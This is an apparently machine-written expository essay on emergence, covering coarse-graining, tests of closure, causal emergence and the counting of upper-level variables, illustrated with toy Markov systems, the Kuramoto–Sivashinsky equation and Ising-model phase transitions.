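# Emergence in complex systems whose upper level needs many variables

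## What is the upper level of a system, and how do we count its variables?

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties or regular behaviour that the parts do not have by themselves. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, gives the examples that a single gold atom is not shiny and a single water molecule is not wet. Scientists disagree about what else the word should cover, but most accounts give the same system a detailed description and a coarser one that works well enough to use without the details. In thermodynamics, the oldest and best-understood case, scientists take it for granted that the coarser description is short.

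A litre of gas at 0 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure holds 2.687 × 10²² molecules, according to the American Meteorological Society's *Loschmidt's number* entry. If the molecules are treated as points, each one needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so a full description of the gas at one instant takes about 1.6 × 10²³ numbers. In *The Problem and the Postulates*, the opening chapter of *Thermodynamics and an Introduction to Thermostatistics*, Callen writes that a computer printing the coordinates for a litre of alcohol, one every microsecond, would need billions of years. An engineer who wants to know whether a gas tank will burst works with its pressure, temperature and volume.

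### Levels and coarse-graining

The list of molecular positions and velocities is the lower level of the gas, the detailed description of its parts. Pressure, temperature and volume make up an upper level, a coarser description that anyone with the full list could compute. The terms are relative. The equations of a flowing fluid are an upper level relative to its molecules, but Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, treat them as the lower level beneath a still coarser description of the patterns in the flow.

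A coarse-graining is a rule that assigns each lower-level state to exactly one upper-level state. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) describes it as a partition of the set of lower-level states into blocks. Each block is one upper-level state, and differences within a block are ignored. Finer blocks keep more information about the lower level.

An upper level that fits that definition can still have many variables. Rounding every molecule's position to the nearest nanometre is a coarse-graining, but it leaves as many numbers as before. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes a rule for a magnet, whose atoms carry tiny magnetic moments called spins. The rule replaces each group of four spins with a single spin, chosen by majority vote. That leaves a quarter of the original number, still an astronomical amount in a real magnet. Rizi's other example averages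 the kinetic energy of all the particles in a gas to get one number, the temperature. The average works because the gas has so many particles. Its relative error shrinks as 1/√N for N particles, so it is less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of gas but about a third for ten particles.

Callen argues that few quantities are needed to describe ordinary matter because measurements average over the motions of its atoms. A camera shutter stays open for about a hundredth of a second, while an atom in a metal bar vibrates about once every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so a photograph averages over some ten trillion vibrations. Visible light cannot resolve a volume with fewer than about a billion atoms in it. Callen illustrates the effect with a row of nine atoms joined by springs, whose motion can be broken into nine patterns of oscillation. In some, neighbouring atoms move against each other, and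 in one the whole row stretches and shrinks together. An observer wearing blurred spectacles would miss the short-wave patterns but still see the slow stretching of the whole row, which corresponds to volume in a three-dimensional body. Energy also survives the averaging because its total does not change with time.

The number of degrees of freedom at a given level is the number of independent values needed to specify a state at that level. *To be or not to be, but where?* (2024) points out that the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas amount to only two independent upper-level variables. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT (where N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant), fixes any one of them once the other two are known.

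An upper level is closed when adding lower-level details to its present and past would not improve predictions of its future. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Software in the natural world* to introduce one of several formal tests of closure. Few possible coarse-grainings are closed. Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that discarding information about the detailed state usually ruins prediction, so a coarse description that still predicts is possible only because of something special about the system.

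Using fewer variables can make a description lose closure, meaning that it no longer predicts its own future states. Suppose a box has gas in one half and a vacuum in the other, and someone opens a valve between them. While the gas rushes across, it has no single pressure, and two numbers cannot predict its state a tenth of a second later. Prediction then requires the density, velocity and temperature of the gas at every point in the box. Once the gas has settled, two numbers are enough again.

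### Three counts that share the name "dimension"

The number of variables at the upper level of that box depends on what we count, and scientists use the word "dimension" for at least three different counts.

- The *state count* is the number of values needed to state the upper-level condition now. McKenzie has this one in mind when he loosely defines the complexity of a system as the number of variables in a complete description of its state.
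- The *constant count* is the number of constants in the upper-level law, the values that someone has to measure or compute before the law predicts anything.
- The *active count* is the number of variables that go on varying independently once transients have died away.

When ink spreads through still water in a sealed tube, the state is a density at every point along the tube, so the state count is infinite. The law needs only one constant, for the rate of spreading. The active count is zero, because the ink evens out and then nothing changes. By contrast, the state of a real gas at rest takes only two numbers, temperature and density, but the usual formula for its pressure is a power series in the density with infinitely many coefficients, which chemists have to determine for each gas.

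The number of constants can shrink while the state still needs many variables. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, showed this with particles hopping along a line. Seven constants gave the probabilities of staying put or of jumping one, two or three sites to either side. After a single hop, an observer could recover all seven equally well from the positions of the particles. After many hops, three combinations of the constants dominated: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread. An observer would need far more data to pin down any further combination. These three are the constants of the diffusion equation, the general form of the law for the ink, but the state of the system was still a whole density profile.

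The same group repeated the exercise on the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each spin points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Their version had 13 constants and a grid of 64 by 64 spins, and was tuned to the critical temperature, at which magnetisation first appears. As they restricted the observations to half of the spins, then to a quarter (1,024 spins), and so on, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside magnetic field kept their influence, while the influence of the other eleven constants faded.

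Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, call the two effects state-space compression and parameter-space compression, and found that they can happen at different times. They fed chaotic signals into a random network of 500 artificial neurons and trained a ten-variable layer on top of it to predict the next point of the signal. Early in training, the layer's behaviour became insensitive to the settings of the network underneath. The index of parameter-space compression rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise complete by about the eighth pass through the data. The layer's ability to predict its own future, relative to what the single neurons could predict, rose more slowly and was halfway through its increase only at about the fortieth pass. Their measure of state-space compression stayed negative throughout, below the threshold at which it would certify emergence,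 so the result concerns the order of the two trends and not how many variables the upper level ended up with.

All three counts come apart in one well-studied equation, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use as a simple model of chaotic flame fronts and similar systems:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = −∂²u/∂x² − ν ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

Here u(x, t) is a quantity that varies around a loop of length L. The first term on the right feeds energy into long waves, the last term drains it from short waves, and the product term on the left passes energy between them. The state is a function of x, so the state count is infinite. The constant count is two, ν and L, but a change of units combines them into the single ratio L/√ν.

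The number of active variables is finite and depends on that ratio. Dissipation damps all but a limited number of patterns so strongly that they drop out of the long-term motion, and the system settles onto a finite-dimensional set of states called an inertial manifold. Ding, Chaté and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating dimension of inertial manifold from unstable periodic orbits*, took ν = 1 and L = 22 and examined 400 repeating solutions within the chaotic motion. Around every one of them, eight directions of motion were entangled with one another and the rest were strongly damped. The simulation used 62 numbers to approximate the function, though the dynamics needed only eight.

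Lengthen the line and the eight becomes 18 at L = 44 and 28 at L = 66. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni (2026), in *A model for the dimension of the inertial manifold of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky*, explain the growth with an energy budget. Break u into waves, start from the longest and keep adding shorter ones until the energy that the whole collection gains equals the energy that it loses. The waves up to that cutoff are the active ones, and each of them takes two numbers, a height and a position, which gives

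d = (L/π) √(5/(3ν)).

The formula yields 9, 18 and 27 for the three lengths above, and 411 for L = 100 with ν = 0.01. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni call the argument heuristic, and it does not prove a bound. But they also trained neural networks to squeeze snapshots of u through a narrow layer and rebuild them, and the width at which the rebuilding stopped improving was close to d in nearly every case. (Estimating a dimension from data is much harder when nobody knows the equation, as with recordings from a brain.)

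### Three sizes of upper level

Upper levels fall into three kinds according to how many variables they have. Some have a few variables, and the number stays the same whatever the size of the system. Only these are properly called low-dimensional. In others the number of variables grows with the system. If it grows in proportion to the system's size, the number is extensive, a word Callen uses for quantities such as volume, which double when two identical systems are combined. In *Spatiotemporal Chaos in Large Systems*, Greenside reviewed evidence that chaos filling a large, uniform system normally behaves this way, with the dimension of the motion becoming proportional to the volume. In the third kind, the state is a function or field with a value at every point in space, and no finite list of numbers gives it exactly.

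A system's size class depends on which variables we count. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has a field as its state, a number of active variables that grows with the system's length L, and two constants at any length, so calling it "low-dimensional" or "high-dimensional" would leave out most of what matters. Measuring at a single length is also not enough to determine the class. The equation has only eight active variables at L = 22, and the growth becomes visible only at larger L.

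As textbooks present them, the famous examples of emergence have a small, fixed number of upper-level variables. Rizi notes that in a magnet, a single order parameter replaces some 10²³ spins. Textbooks similarly use one or a few amplitudes to describe the light in a laser, or the flow in the rolls that form when a layer of fluid is heated from below. One reason so few variables are enough is that these accounts stay close to the point where the order first appears. Hohenberg and Krekhov show that just past the threshold of a pattern such as convection, the properties of that threshold alone determine the behaviour, so very different systems obey the same equation. They concentrate on the region near the threshold because their methods hold only there, but they add that it need not be the most interesting regime for patterns in driven systems.

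These cases are in the textbooks partly because physicists could solve them, and even they can need many variables when conditions are less favourable. A few amplitudes describe convection in a container a few rolls wide. In a very wide container, the strength and spacing of the rolls can vary from place to place, so Hohenberg and Krekhov's amplitude becomes a function of position. A magnet whose regions are magnetised in different directions likewise needs a map of its magnetisation, since the overall average may be close to zero.

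A coarse description with a million variables would still greatly compress a system of 10²³ microscopic variables, and it could still be closed. But the standard tools for explaining emergence were developed for upper levels with only a few variables. What happens to the idea of emergence when the upper level needs hundreds of variables, millions, or a whole field?

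## When does an upper-level description count as emergent?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the word "emergence" explains nothing. He uses the statement that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as an example and writes that after learning it, "You can make no new predictions." If a phenomenon is emergent whenever it arises from the interaction of many smaller things, then everything larger than a quark is emergent and the word rules nothing out. He suggests deleting "emergent" from any sentence that contains it and checking whether the sentence has lost any content. He accepts the phrase "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with moving parts, such as general relativity, which derives gravity from the curvature of spacetime.

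One reply is that calling a property emergent rules out its parts already having that property. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a blogger writing as DragonGod argues that if consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then no single neuron is even slightly conscious, so a conscious neuron would refute the claim. A commenter called gjm objected that this test excludes very little. No neuron weighs more than a kilogram, so the brain's property of weighing more than a kilogram would be as emergent as its ability to appreciate Mozart.

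Closure makes a better reply, because a description can fail to be closed.

### Four states and two blocks

Suppose a system has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and once a second it either moves to another state or stays where it is. A coarse-graining puts states 1 and 2 into block A and states 3 and 4 into block B. From any state, the system has a 0.9 probability of being in the same block a second later, and it is equally likely to be in either state of the block it ends up in. An observer who knows only that the system is in A can forecast that it will still be in A a second later with probability 0.9. Knowing whether it is in state 1 or state 2 would not change that forecast. The same holds for block B, so the blocks are closed.

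If we lower the probability of staying in A from state 2 to 0.6 and change nothing else, the blocks are no longer closed. An observer who knows only the block has to average the two cases and forecast 0.75, while one who knows the state can forecast 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the state. We can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. While the system is in A, the first observer's uncertainty about the next block is 0.81 bits, and the second observer's is 0.72 bits on average.

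An experimenter could therefore refute the claim that A and B are closed by starting the system many times in state 1 and many times in state 2, and finding that it leaves A more often from one than from the other. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the prediction comes from the claim about A and B, and that the word "emergent" adds nothing to it. But the word can still name levels that pass a stated test. His complaint holds against anyone who calls consciousness or a market crash emergent without naming the upper-level variables, because no observation could then refute the claim.

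### More efficient prediction

Closure alone cannot define emergence, because it is too easy to achieve. If we put all four states into a single block, we can be certain that the system will be in that block a second from now. The statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed an extra condition in 2001 in his online notebook *Emergent Properties*. On his account, one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and an observer can predict it more efficiently than the other set.

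The first condition only means that the upper level is a coarse-graining of the lower one. Philosophers often say that higher-level properties "supervene" on lower-level ones, meaning that the higher level can't differ unless the lower level does. Shalizi shows that this is equivalent to the higher level being a coarse-graining of the lower.

The second condition needs a definition of efficiency, which Shalizi and the physicist Cristopher Moore gave in *What Is a Macrostate?* (posted in 2003, published in a journal in 2025). Specifying the state that matters for prediction takes a certain amount of information, and the efficiency is the fraction of that information that bears on the future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, where the only upper-level variable that still fluctuates is the internal energy. Specifying the energy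 takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, fluctuations add 4.4 bits of uncertainty, so the other 28.9 bits carry over and the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying all the atoms takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of those bits carry over, even though the time step for the atoms is just a nanosecond. The energy is a function of the atoms and is more efficiently predictable, so it emerges from them.

Coarse-graining does not always raise the efficiency. Shalizi and Moore mention that the physicist James Crutchfield calls the opposite case "submergence". A single block containing every state does not count as emergent either, since it carries no information about the future.

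Shalizi and Moore also describe how to find good upper-level variables, which they call macrostates. The observer starts with quantities she can measure and cares about, and checks whether knowing their past values as well as their present ones improves her predictions. If so, she sorts the past records into groups, putting two records together when they lead to the same forecast. These groups are the coarsest description that keeps all the predictive information in her records. The refining stops there, because the present group alone is enough to predict the next one.

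An observer can often replace the record of the past with one extra measurement. The response of a piece of iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it, but an observer who also measures its present magnetisation can ignore that history. The procedure can also remove distinctions that do not help prediction. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, and either end of that direction can be called the front. An observer who recorded the direction as an arrow could merge each arrow with its opposite without losing any predictive power, because the choice between them is arbitrary.

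On this account, the observer chooses the starting measurements and the system's dynamics determine the rest, so two observers of the same system can correctly arrive at different macrostates. Take the four-state system in which state 2 stays in A with probability 0.6. An observer who can see all four states should merge 3 and 4, because they lead to the same future, and keep 1 and 2 separate, which gives her three macrostates. For an observer who can see only the blocks, A and B are already macrostates. Whenever the system is in A, it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, whatever happened earlier, so the probability of staying is always 0.75 and the record of past blocks doesn't improve her predictions.

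But A and B are not closed in this version of the system. The second observer forecasts as well as her records allow, but she cannot tell from them that someone who could see the states would forecast better. A test of closure therefore has to compare the upper level with the lower level directly.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues make that comparison by building two predictors of the upper level's future, one using only the upper level's own past and the other using the full lower-level past. Each predictor groups together pasts that lead to the same forecast, as in Shalizi and Moore's procedure.

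The upper level has *informational closure* if both predictors have the same amount of information about its future. It has *causal closure* if the two predictors sort pasts in the same way, so that every lower-level difference that matters to the upper level's future is visible at the upper level. An experimenter who sets the upper-level variables then has all the control over their future that anyone could have, and does not need to adjust the details underneath. (This holds only if the lower-level description is itself complete. Otherwise, the comparison yields a best guess about causes from the available data.)

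*Computational closure* uses a third sorting, which groups lower-level pasts that lead to the same forecast of the lower level's own future. An upper level is computationally closed if we can get its groups by merging whole lower-level groups. A scientist could then derive the upper level's theory by simplifying the lower level's theory.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is informationally closed exactly when it is causally closed. Two predictors could in principle hold equal amounts of information while sorting pasts differently, but here the upper level's past is a function of the lower level's past. If it retains all the information that bears on the upper level's future, it also retains every distinction that matters for predicting that future, so both levels sort pasts in the same way. The same paper also proves that a causally closed level is computationally closed, provided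 that the coarse-graining depends only on the system's present state.

Computational closure does not imply causal closure, as the four-state system with the 0.6 shows. The lower level's groups are state 1, state 2, and the pair of states 3 and 4. Merging the first two gives A and B, which are exactly the groups needed for the block record, so the blocks are computationally closed. They are not causally closed, because the difference between states 1 and 2 affects the next block but cannot be seen from the blocks alone.

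Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme case, also with four states in two blocks. The system always goes from states 1 and 3 to A and from states 2 and 4 to B, landing on either state of the block at random. The sequence of blocks looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so the best predictor that uses only blocks has a single group. Merging all the groups of the lower-level predictor trivially gives that group, so the blocks are computationally closed. But the present state determines the next block. Computational closure can therefore hold even when the blocks lose all the information that could have predicted the next one, and informational or causal closure is the better test of whether the lower-level details matter.

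One case study is the Ehrenfest model, a simplified gas in a container with two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, there are 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, or about a trillion, but the number of molecules in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. If there are z molecules on the left, this number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are on the left, so the number is causally closed, and therefore computationally closed, whatever arrangement the gas starts in. A program can simulate the number exactly without representing individual molecules.

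Some coarse-grainings that pass the test are uninteresting. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is informationally closed because nothing at either level helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues filter out such cases by looking at the predictor, which has only one group for pure noise. A system can also have several interesting closed levels at once. In their example of a walker moving at random around a network of tightly connected communities, the community the walker is in forms one closed level, and the size of that community forms another, coarser one.

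### Causal emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his co-authors proposed a rival measure of emergence, called causal emergence, which compares the strength of cause-and-effect relationships at different levels of description. In principle, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the setting gives about the next state. This quantity is the *effective information*. If a coarse-graining has more effective information than the lower level, the coarser description is causally emergent. This can happen because a block averages out noise in its members, much as an error-correcting code protects a message.

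In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revises the theory and acknowledges two problems with the original. The original relied on effective information, which some critics reject because it assumes that all interventions have equal weight, and it picked out a single best scale in systems that seem to work at several. The new version gives each scale a score between 0 and 1, equal to its determinism minus its degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state, and degeneracy is high when many different states lead to the same next state.

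A scale gets credit only for what it adds to the scales beneath it. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compute this for every possible coarse-graining of small systems. In one six-state system, the lower level scores 0.63. Grouping the states poorly lowers the score to 0.13, while grouping them into suitable pairs, with the same number of blocks, raises it to 0.84. Another system has five states and 52 possible coarse-grainings, and only five of them contribute anything, counting the lower level itself. The largest contribution comes from the grouping a person would probably choose, which separates a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states.

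In the version of the earlier four-state system where every state stays in its block with probability 0.9, the four states score 0.27 and the two blocks score 0.53. But setting the state gives 0.53 bits of information about the next state, and setting the block gives the same amount about the next block. The score doubles because the formula divides by the maximum possible information, which is two bits for four states and one bit for two blocks. The original measure did not include this division, so it would show no causal emergence here.

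In the version with the 0.6, the score still rises, from 0.19 to 0.34, although the blocks are not closed. Hoel discards coarse-grainings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the level below, but A and B pass that check if "setting the system to A" means choosing state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The score can therefore rise while lower-level details still matter. A rise means only that the relationships between blocks are tighter, relative to the number of blocks, than the relationships between states.

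The main criticism concerns the equal weights. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the upper level loses its advantage if we weight the states by how often the system visits them. The measure then becomes the ordinary mutual information between present and future, which coarse-graining cannot increase. Comolatti and Hoel reply to this criticism in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They tested a range of measures of causation with three ways of weighting the interventions, and only the combination of effective information and observed frequencies showed no causal emergence.

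Hoel also gives a reason not to rely on observed frequencies. His blog post *I figured out how to engineer emergence* describes a system that has settled into state 6 and stays there. An observer might conclude that only state 6 leads to state 6, but an experimenter who moves the system to state 5 discovers that state 5 leads there too.

That is a good argument for intervening, but it does not show that every intervention should have the same weight. The choice of weights matters most when blocks have different sizes. Suppose one block contains three states and another contains one. Equal weights on the states put the system in the larger block three-quarters of the time, while equal weights on the blocks put it there half the time. The two scores then come from different experiments as well as different descriptions. The original theory also needs someone to supply a coarse-graining or search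 for the best one, and the search becomes very demanding in large systems, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues note in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023). Even eight states allow 4,140 coarse-grainings.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson also argues more broadly that causal emergence adds nothing fundamental to the ordinary scientific view. On that view, the universe is made of quantum fields, but they are the wrong place to start when explaining why American air travel has become so bad. This objection does not count against using causal emergence to compare descriptions, although the weighting problem does. Closure is a more direct test of whether an upper level works on its own terms.

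### One hundred units

The four-state examples all had very short upper levels. To see whether closure depends on that, we can take 100 copies of the first version of the four-state system, in which every state stays in its block with probability 0.9. The lower level now has 4¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰. One natural upper level is the number of copies in block B, and the other is the full list of 100 block values, one for each copy.

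If the units do not affect one another, the count and the list are both closed. Each second, a unit in B stays there with probability 0.9, and a unit in A moves to B with probability 0.1. If the count is now 30, its expected value a second later is 30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.1 = 34, with random variation of about three either way. This is true whichever 30 units are in B and whatever state each is in. The list is closed because each unit's next block depends only on its present block.

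By Shalizi's criterion, the list is a better upper level than the count, even though the count is far shorter. Specifying the list takes 100 bits, 53 of which help predict the next list, so its efficiency is 0.53. Specifying the count takes about 4.4 bits, only about 0.7 of which help predict the next count, so its efficiency is 0.17. The count is submergent because it is a function of the list and is less efficiently predictable.

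Now suppose the units influence one another. Each unit has three others as inputs. If at least two of them are in B, the unit will be in B a second later with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. As before, it takes either state of its block at random. The wiring is irregular, since 60 of the units all have units 1, 2 and 3 as their inputs, while the inputs of the other 40 are scattered among units 4 to 100.

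Suppose three units are in B. If they are units 1, 2 and 3, then 60 units each have a 0.9 probability of being in B a second later and 40 each have a 0.1 probability, so the expected count is 58. If no two of the three feed the same unit, the expected count is 10. The current count is three in both cases, so it is not enough to predict the next count and is no longer closed. Past counts might give some clue about which units are in B, but not enough to replace the list.

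The list is still closed because the rule depends only on the block values of the inputs. It would stop being closed if units in state 1 and state 2 affected their neighbours differently. The count is not closed here because the wiring makes some units much more influential than others. If every unit responded to the total number of units in B, the count would be closed again, even though the units interact.

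A particular irregular network may have a shorter closed description, but this isn't guaranteed, and finding one is a separate problem. The list of 100 values satisfies informational, causal and computational closure. It leaves out which of two states each unit is in, so it is a coarse-graining with 100 variables.

Closed levels that grow in this way also appear in less artificial models. Rosas and colleagues discuss simulations of people, such as refugees, moving between places. Under certain conditions, the list of how many people are in each place is closed, so the upper level needs one variable per place, however many people there are. Shalizi and Moore propose a much longer list for a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms have conflicting interactions. Its spins can get stuck for very long times in any of a huge number of arrangements, and the proposed macrostate is the set of probabilities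 of finding the magnet in each one.

None of these definitions of closure limits the number of upper-level variables. They compare what an observer can predict with and without the lower-level details, and that comparison works the same way for one variable or a million. Shalizi's extra condition sets no limit either, because efficiency is a ratio. For the independent units, the efficiency of the list is 0.53 whether there is one unit or a million. Some theorists regard drastic compression as essential to emergence, but they have to add it as a separate requirement.

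## How does a phase transition yield one or a few order parameters?

Rizi illustrates drastic compression with a fridge magnet, which loses its magnetism when heated past about 450 °C. This loss is a *phase transition*, a sharp change in the collective state of a very large system as some quantity, the *control parameter*, passes a critical value. Here the control parameter is temperature. The *order parameter* is the upper-level variable that shows which form of collective order the system is in. For the magnet, it is the magnetisation, a measure of how far the spins line up.

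### From N equations to one

In the Ising model, an up spin counts as +1 and a down spin as −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement with total energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so at low temperature most neighbouring spins agree. At high temperature, energy differences affect the probabilities less, and the magnet is disordered because far more arrangements are disordered than ordered.

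Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, begins with a single spin in a magnetic field. Write h for the strength of the field relative to the temperature, so that the probabilities of up and down are proportional to e^h and e^(−h). The average value of the spin is then

(e^h − e^(−h)) / (e^h + e^(−h)) = tanh h.

In a magnet with no outside field, the neighbours take the place of the field. For a spin with z neighbours, h is J/kT times the sum of the neighbours' values, and that sum fluctuates. The French physicist Pierre Weiss made the problem solvable by replacing each neighbour with its average, an approximation that physicists call mean-field theory. This still leaves N equations for N averages, one for each spin. But if all the sites have the same surroundings, all the averages equal the same number m, and the N equations become one:

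m = tanh(m Tc/T), where Tc = zJ/k.

The reduction to one variable depends on the sites being alike. If the couplings differed from pair to pair, as they do in a spin glass, the averages would differ too.

One solution is always m = 0. To look for others, we can put a guess for m into the right-hand side and see whether the result is larger or smaller than the guess. At T = 0.9 Tc, a guess of 0.3 gives 0.32 and a guess of 0.8 gives 0.71. Repeating the step from either guess leads to m ≈ 0.525, and by symmetry −0.525 is also a solution. Above Tc, the magnetisation is zero because m = 0 is the only solution. Since tanh x is less than x for any positive x, the right-hand side is less than m Tc/T for any positive m, and m Tc/T is itself less than m.

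Mean-field theory is only approximate. On a flat square grid it puts the critical temperature at 4J/k, while Lars Onsager's exact solution gives about 2.27J/k. For spins along a line it gives a transition at 2J/k, but Ernst Ising had shown that there is none. Kadanoff explains that a line has no transition because heat always breaks the alignment somewhere, and one break disconnects the spins on either side. On a grid, other chains of neighbours still connect them.

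### Landau's expansion

The solution m = 0 still exists below Tc, so we need a reason why the magnet leaves it. In equilibrium a system minimises its free energy, which is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy (a measure of how many arrangements are available). Near Tc, where m is small, the mean-field free energy per spin, in units of kT and apart from a constant, is

f = ½ t m² + m⁴/12, where t = 1 − Tc/T.

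Above Tc, t is positive and the curve has one valley, at m = 0. Below Tc, t is negative, and m = 0 becomes the top of a hill between two valleys at m = ±√(−3t). At 0.99 Tc this formula gives 0.174, and the full equation gives 0.173. The formula is less accurate at 0.9 Tc, where it gives 0.577 instead of 0.525, because m is no longer small.

In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau saw that he could write such a formula knowing almost nothing about the atoms. Flipping every spin cannot change the free energy, so the formula has no odd powers of m. The coefficient of m² has to change sign at the transition, and the m⁴ term stops m from growing without limit. Any system with a one-number order parameter and the same symmetry should therefore have the same formula, with different coefficients.

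The order parameter is not always obvious. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, so the ordinary magnetisation is zero even when the order is perfect. The order parameter is instead the magnetisation calculated with the sign of every other spin reversed. For a liquid turning into a gas, it is the difference between the density and its value at the critical point.

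### Broken symmetry

The Ising magnet's law is the same for up and down, but below Tc the magnet points one way. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) uses it to argue that large systems need concepts of their own, even though their atoms obey the known laws. For example, physicists knew every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

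Anderson traces the effect through molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second, so in the long run neither orientation is favoured. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, do not invert at all. In a crystal with an electric polarisation, the opposite polarisation has the same energy, but the crystal would take longer than the age of the universe to reach it.

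In the mean-field magnet at 0.9 Tc, the energy barrier between the two valleys is about 0.008 kT per spin. For ten spins the barrier is 0.08 kT, and heat carries them over it all the time. For 10,000 spins it is about 80 kT, and the chance that heat supplies that much energy at any given moment is around 10⁻³⁵. A real magnet can lower the barrier by reversing one region at a time, but below Tc the barrier still grows with the magnet's size. Lasting magnetisation is therefore a property of large collections of spins.

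Symmetry also determines how many numbers make up the order parameter. A magnet whose spins can point only up or down needs one, and a magnet whose spins can point in any direction needs three. A superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, needs two, the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. These counts do not depend on how many atoms a uniform system contains.

### Why so few constants matter

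Landau's formula predicts that the magnetisation just below Tc grows as the square root of Tc − T. The corresponding difference in density between a liquid and its vapour grows with a power of about one third instead, as Johannes van der Waals already knew in the nineteenth century. The discrepancy comes from fluctuations close to Tc, where spins line up in patches. The typical distance over which spins stay correlated, the *correlation length*, grows without limit as an infinite magnet approaches Tc, so an average represents a spin's neighbours badly.

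Around 1970 Kenneth Wilson completed a method for dealing with patches of every size, the renormalisation group, which coarse-grains in stages. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, break each stage into three steps:

1. Replace each two-by-two block of spins with a single spin, as in Rizi's majority-vote rule.
2. Work out the law for the block spins by adding up the probabilities of all the detailed arrangements that lead to the same blocks. The new law usually contains interactions that the old one lacked, such as couplings between blocks that are not neighbours.
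3. Shrink the picture so that the blocks are one unit apart, which lets us compare the two laws constant by constant.

Repeating the stage produces a sequence of laws. At the critical temperature, the patches come in all sizes, so the coarse picture looks statistically like the detailed one, and the sequence approaches a *fixed point*, a law that the three steps leave unchanged.

Near a fixed point, each stage multiplies certain combinations of the constants by 2^y, with a different y for each combination. For the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 15/8 for the external magnetic field and 1 for the distance from the critical temperature, Tc. After ten stages, when a block is 1,024 sites wide, the field has grown by a factor of about 440,000 and the distance from Tc by a factor of about 1,000. A combination with y = −2 has shrunk by a factor of about a million. Physicists call combinations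 that grow *relevant* and those that shrink *irrelevant*.

Systems that differ only in irrelevant constants approach the same fixed point and have the same critical behaviour, which physicists call *universality*. The liquid–gas transition shares its fixed point with Ising-type magnets, although their atoms have little in common. The number of relevant constants equals the number of quantities an experimenter has to adjust to reach the critical point: temperature and field for the magnet, temperature and pressure for the fluid. Systems share the same critical behaviour only close to the critical point. A fridge magnet at room temperature is far from it, and its strength depends on what it is made of.

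### Measuring how the other constants fade

Machta and colleagues measured this fading by how much data an observer would need to determine each constant. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of the observations change when the constants change slightly. Its eigenvectors are independent combinations of the constants, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the data are to one combination. If the sensitivity falls to a tenth, an observer needs ten times as much data for the same precision.

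In their model of hopping particles, each sensitivity eventually follows its own power of the number of hops, t. These are the first five:

| Combination of constants | Sensitivity grows as | Effect of 100 times as many hops |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times higher |
| Average drift | t^(1/2) | 10 times higher |
| Speed of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times lower |
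| Lopsidedness of the spread | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times lower |
| Weight of the tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times lower |

The diffusion equation can stop at the third row because random motion always involves some spreading, and the combination that describes spreading is stronger than the later ones.

In the Ising model at its critical temperature, by contrast, two of the 13 sensitivities stood out even when the observer saw every spin, because the fluctuations already extended over long distances. The other eleven were of similar size. Each halving of the number of observed spins cut these eleven by factors of about 2, 8 or 32, in agreement with the renormalisation group. Machta and colleagues also point to models of cell signalling and radioactive decay with a similar spread of sensitivities, although nobody can coarse-grain such models in the same systematic way. A model can therefore have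 only a few important constants without a phase transition.

### Few constants, many variables

As with the hopping particles, a description with few constants can still need many variables to specify the state. After ten stages of grouping spins into blocks, a three-dimensional magnet of 10²³ spins still has about 10¹⁴ block spins.

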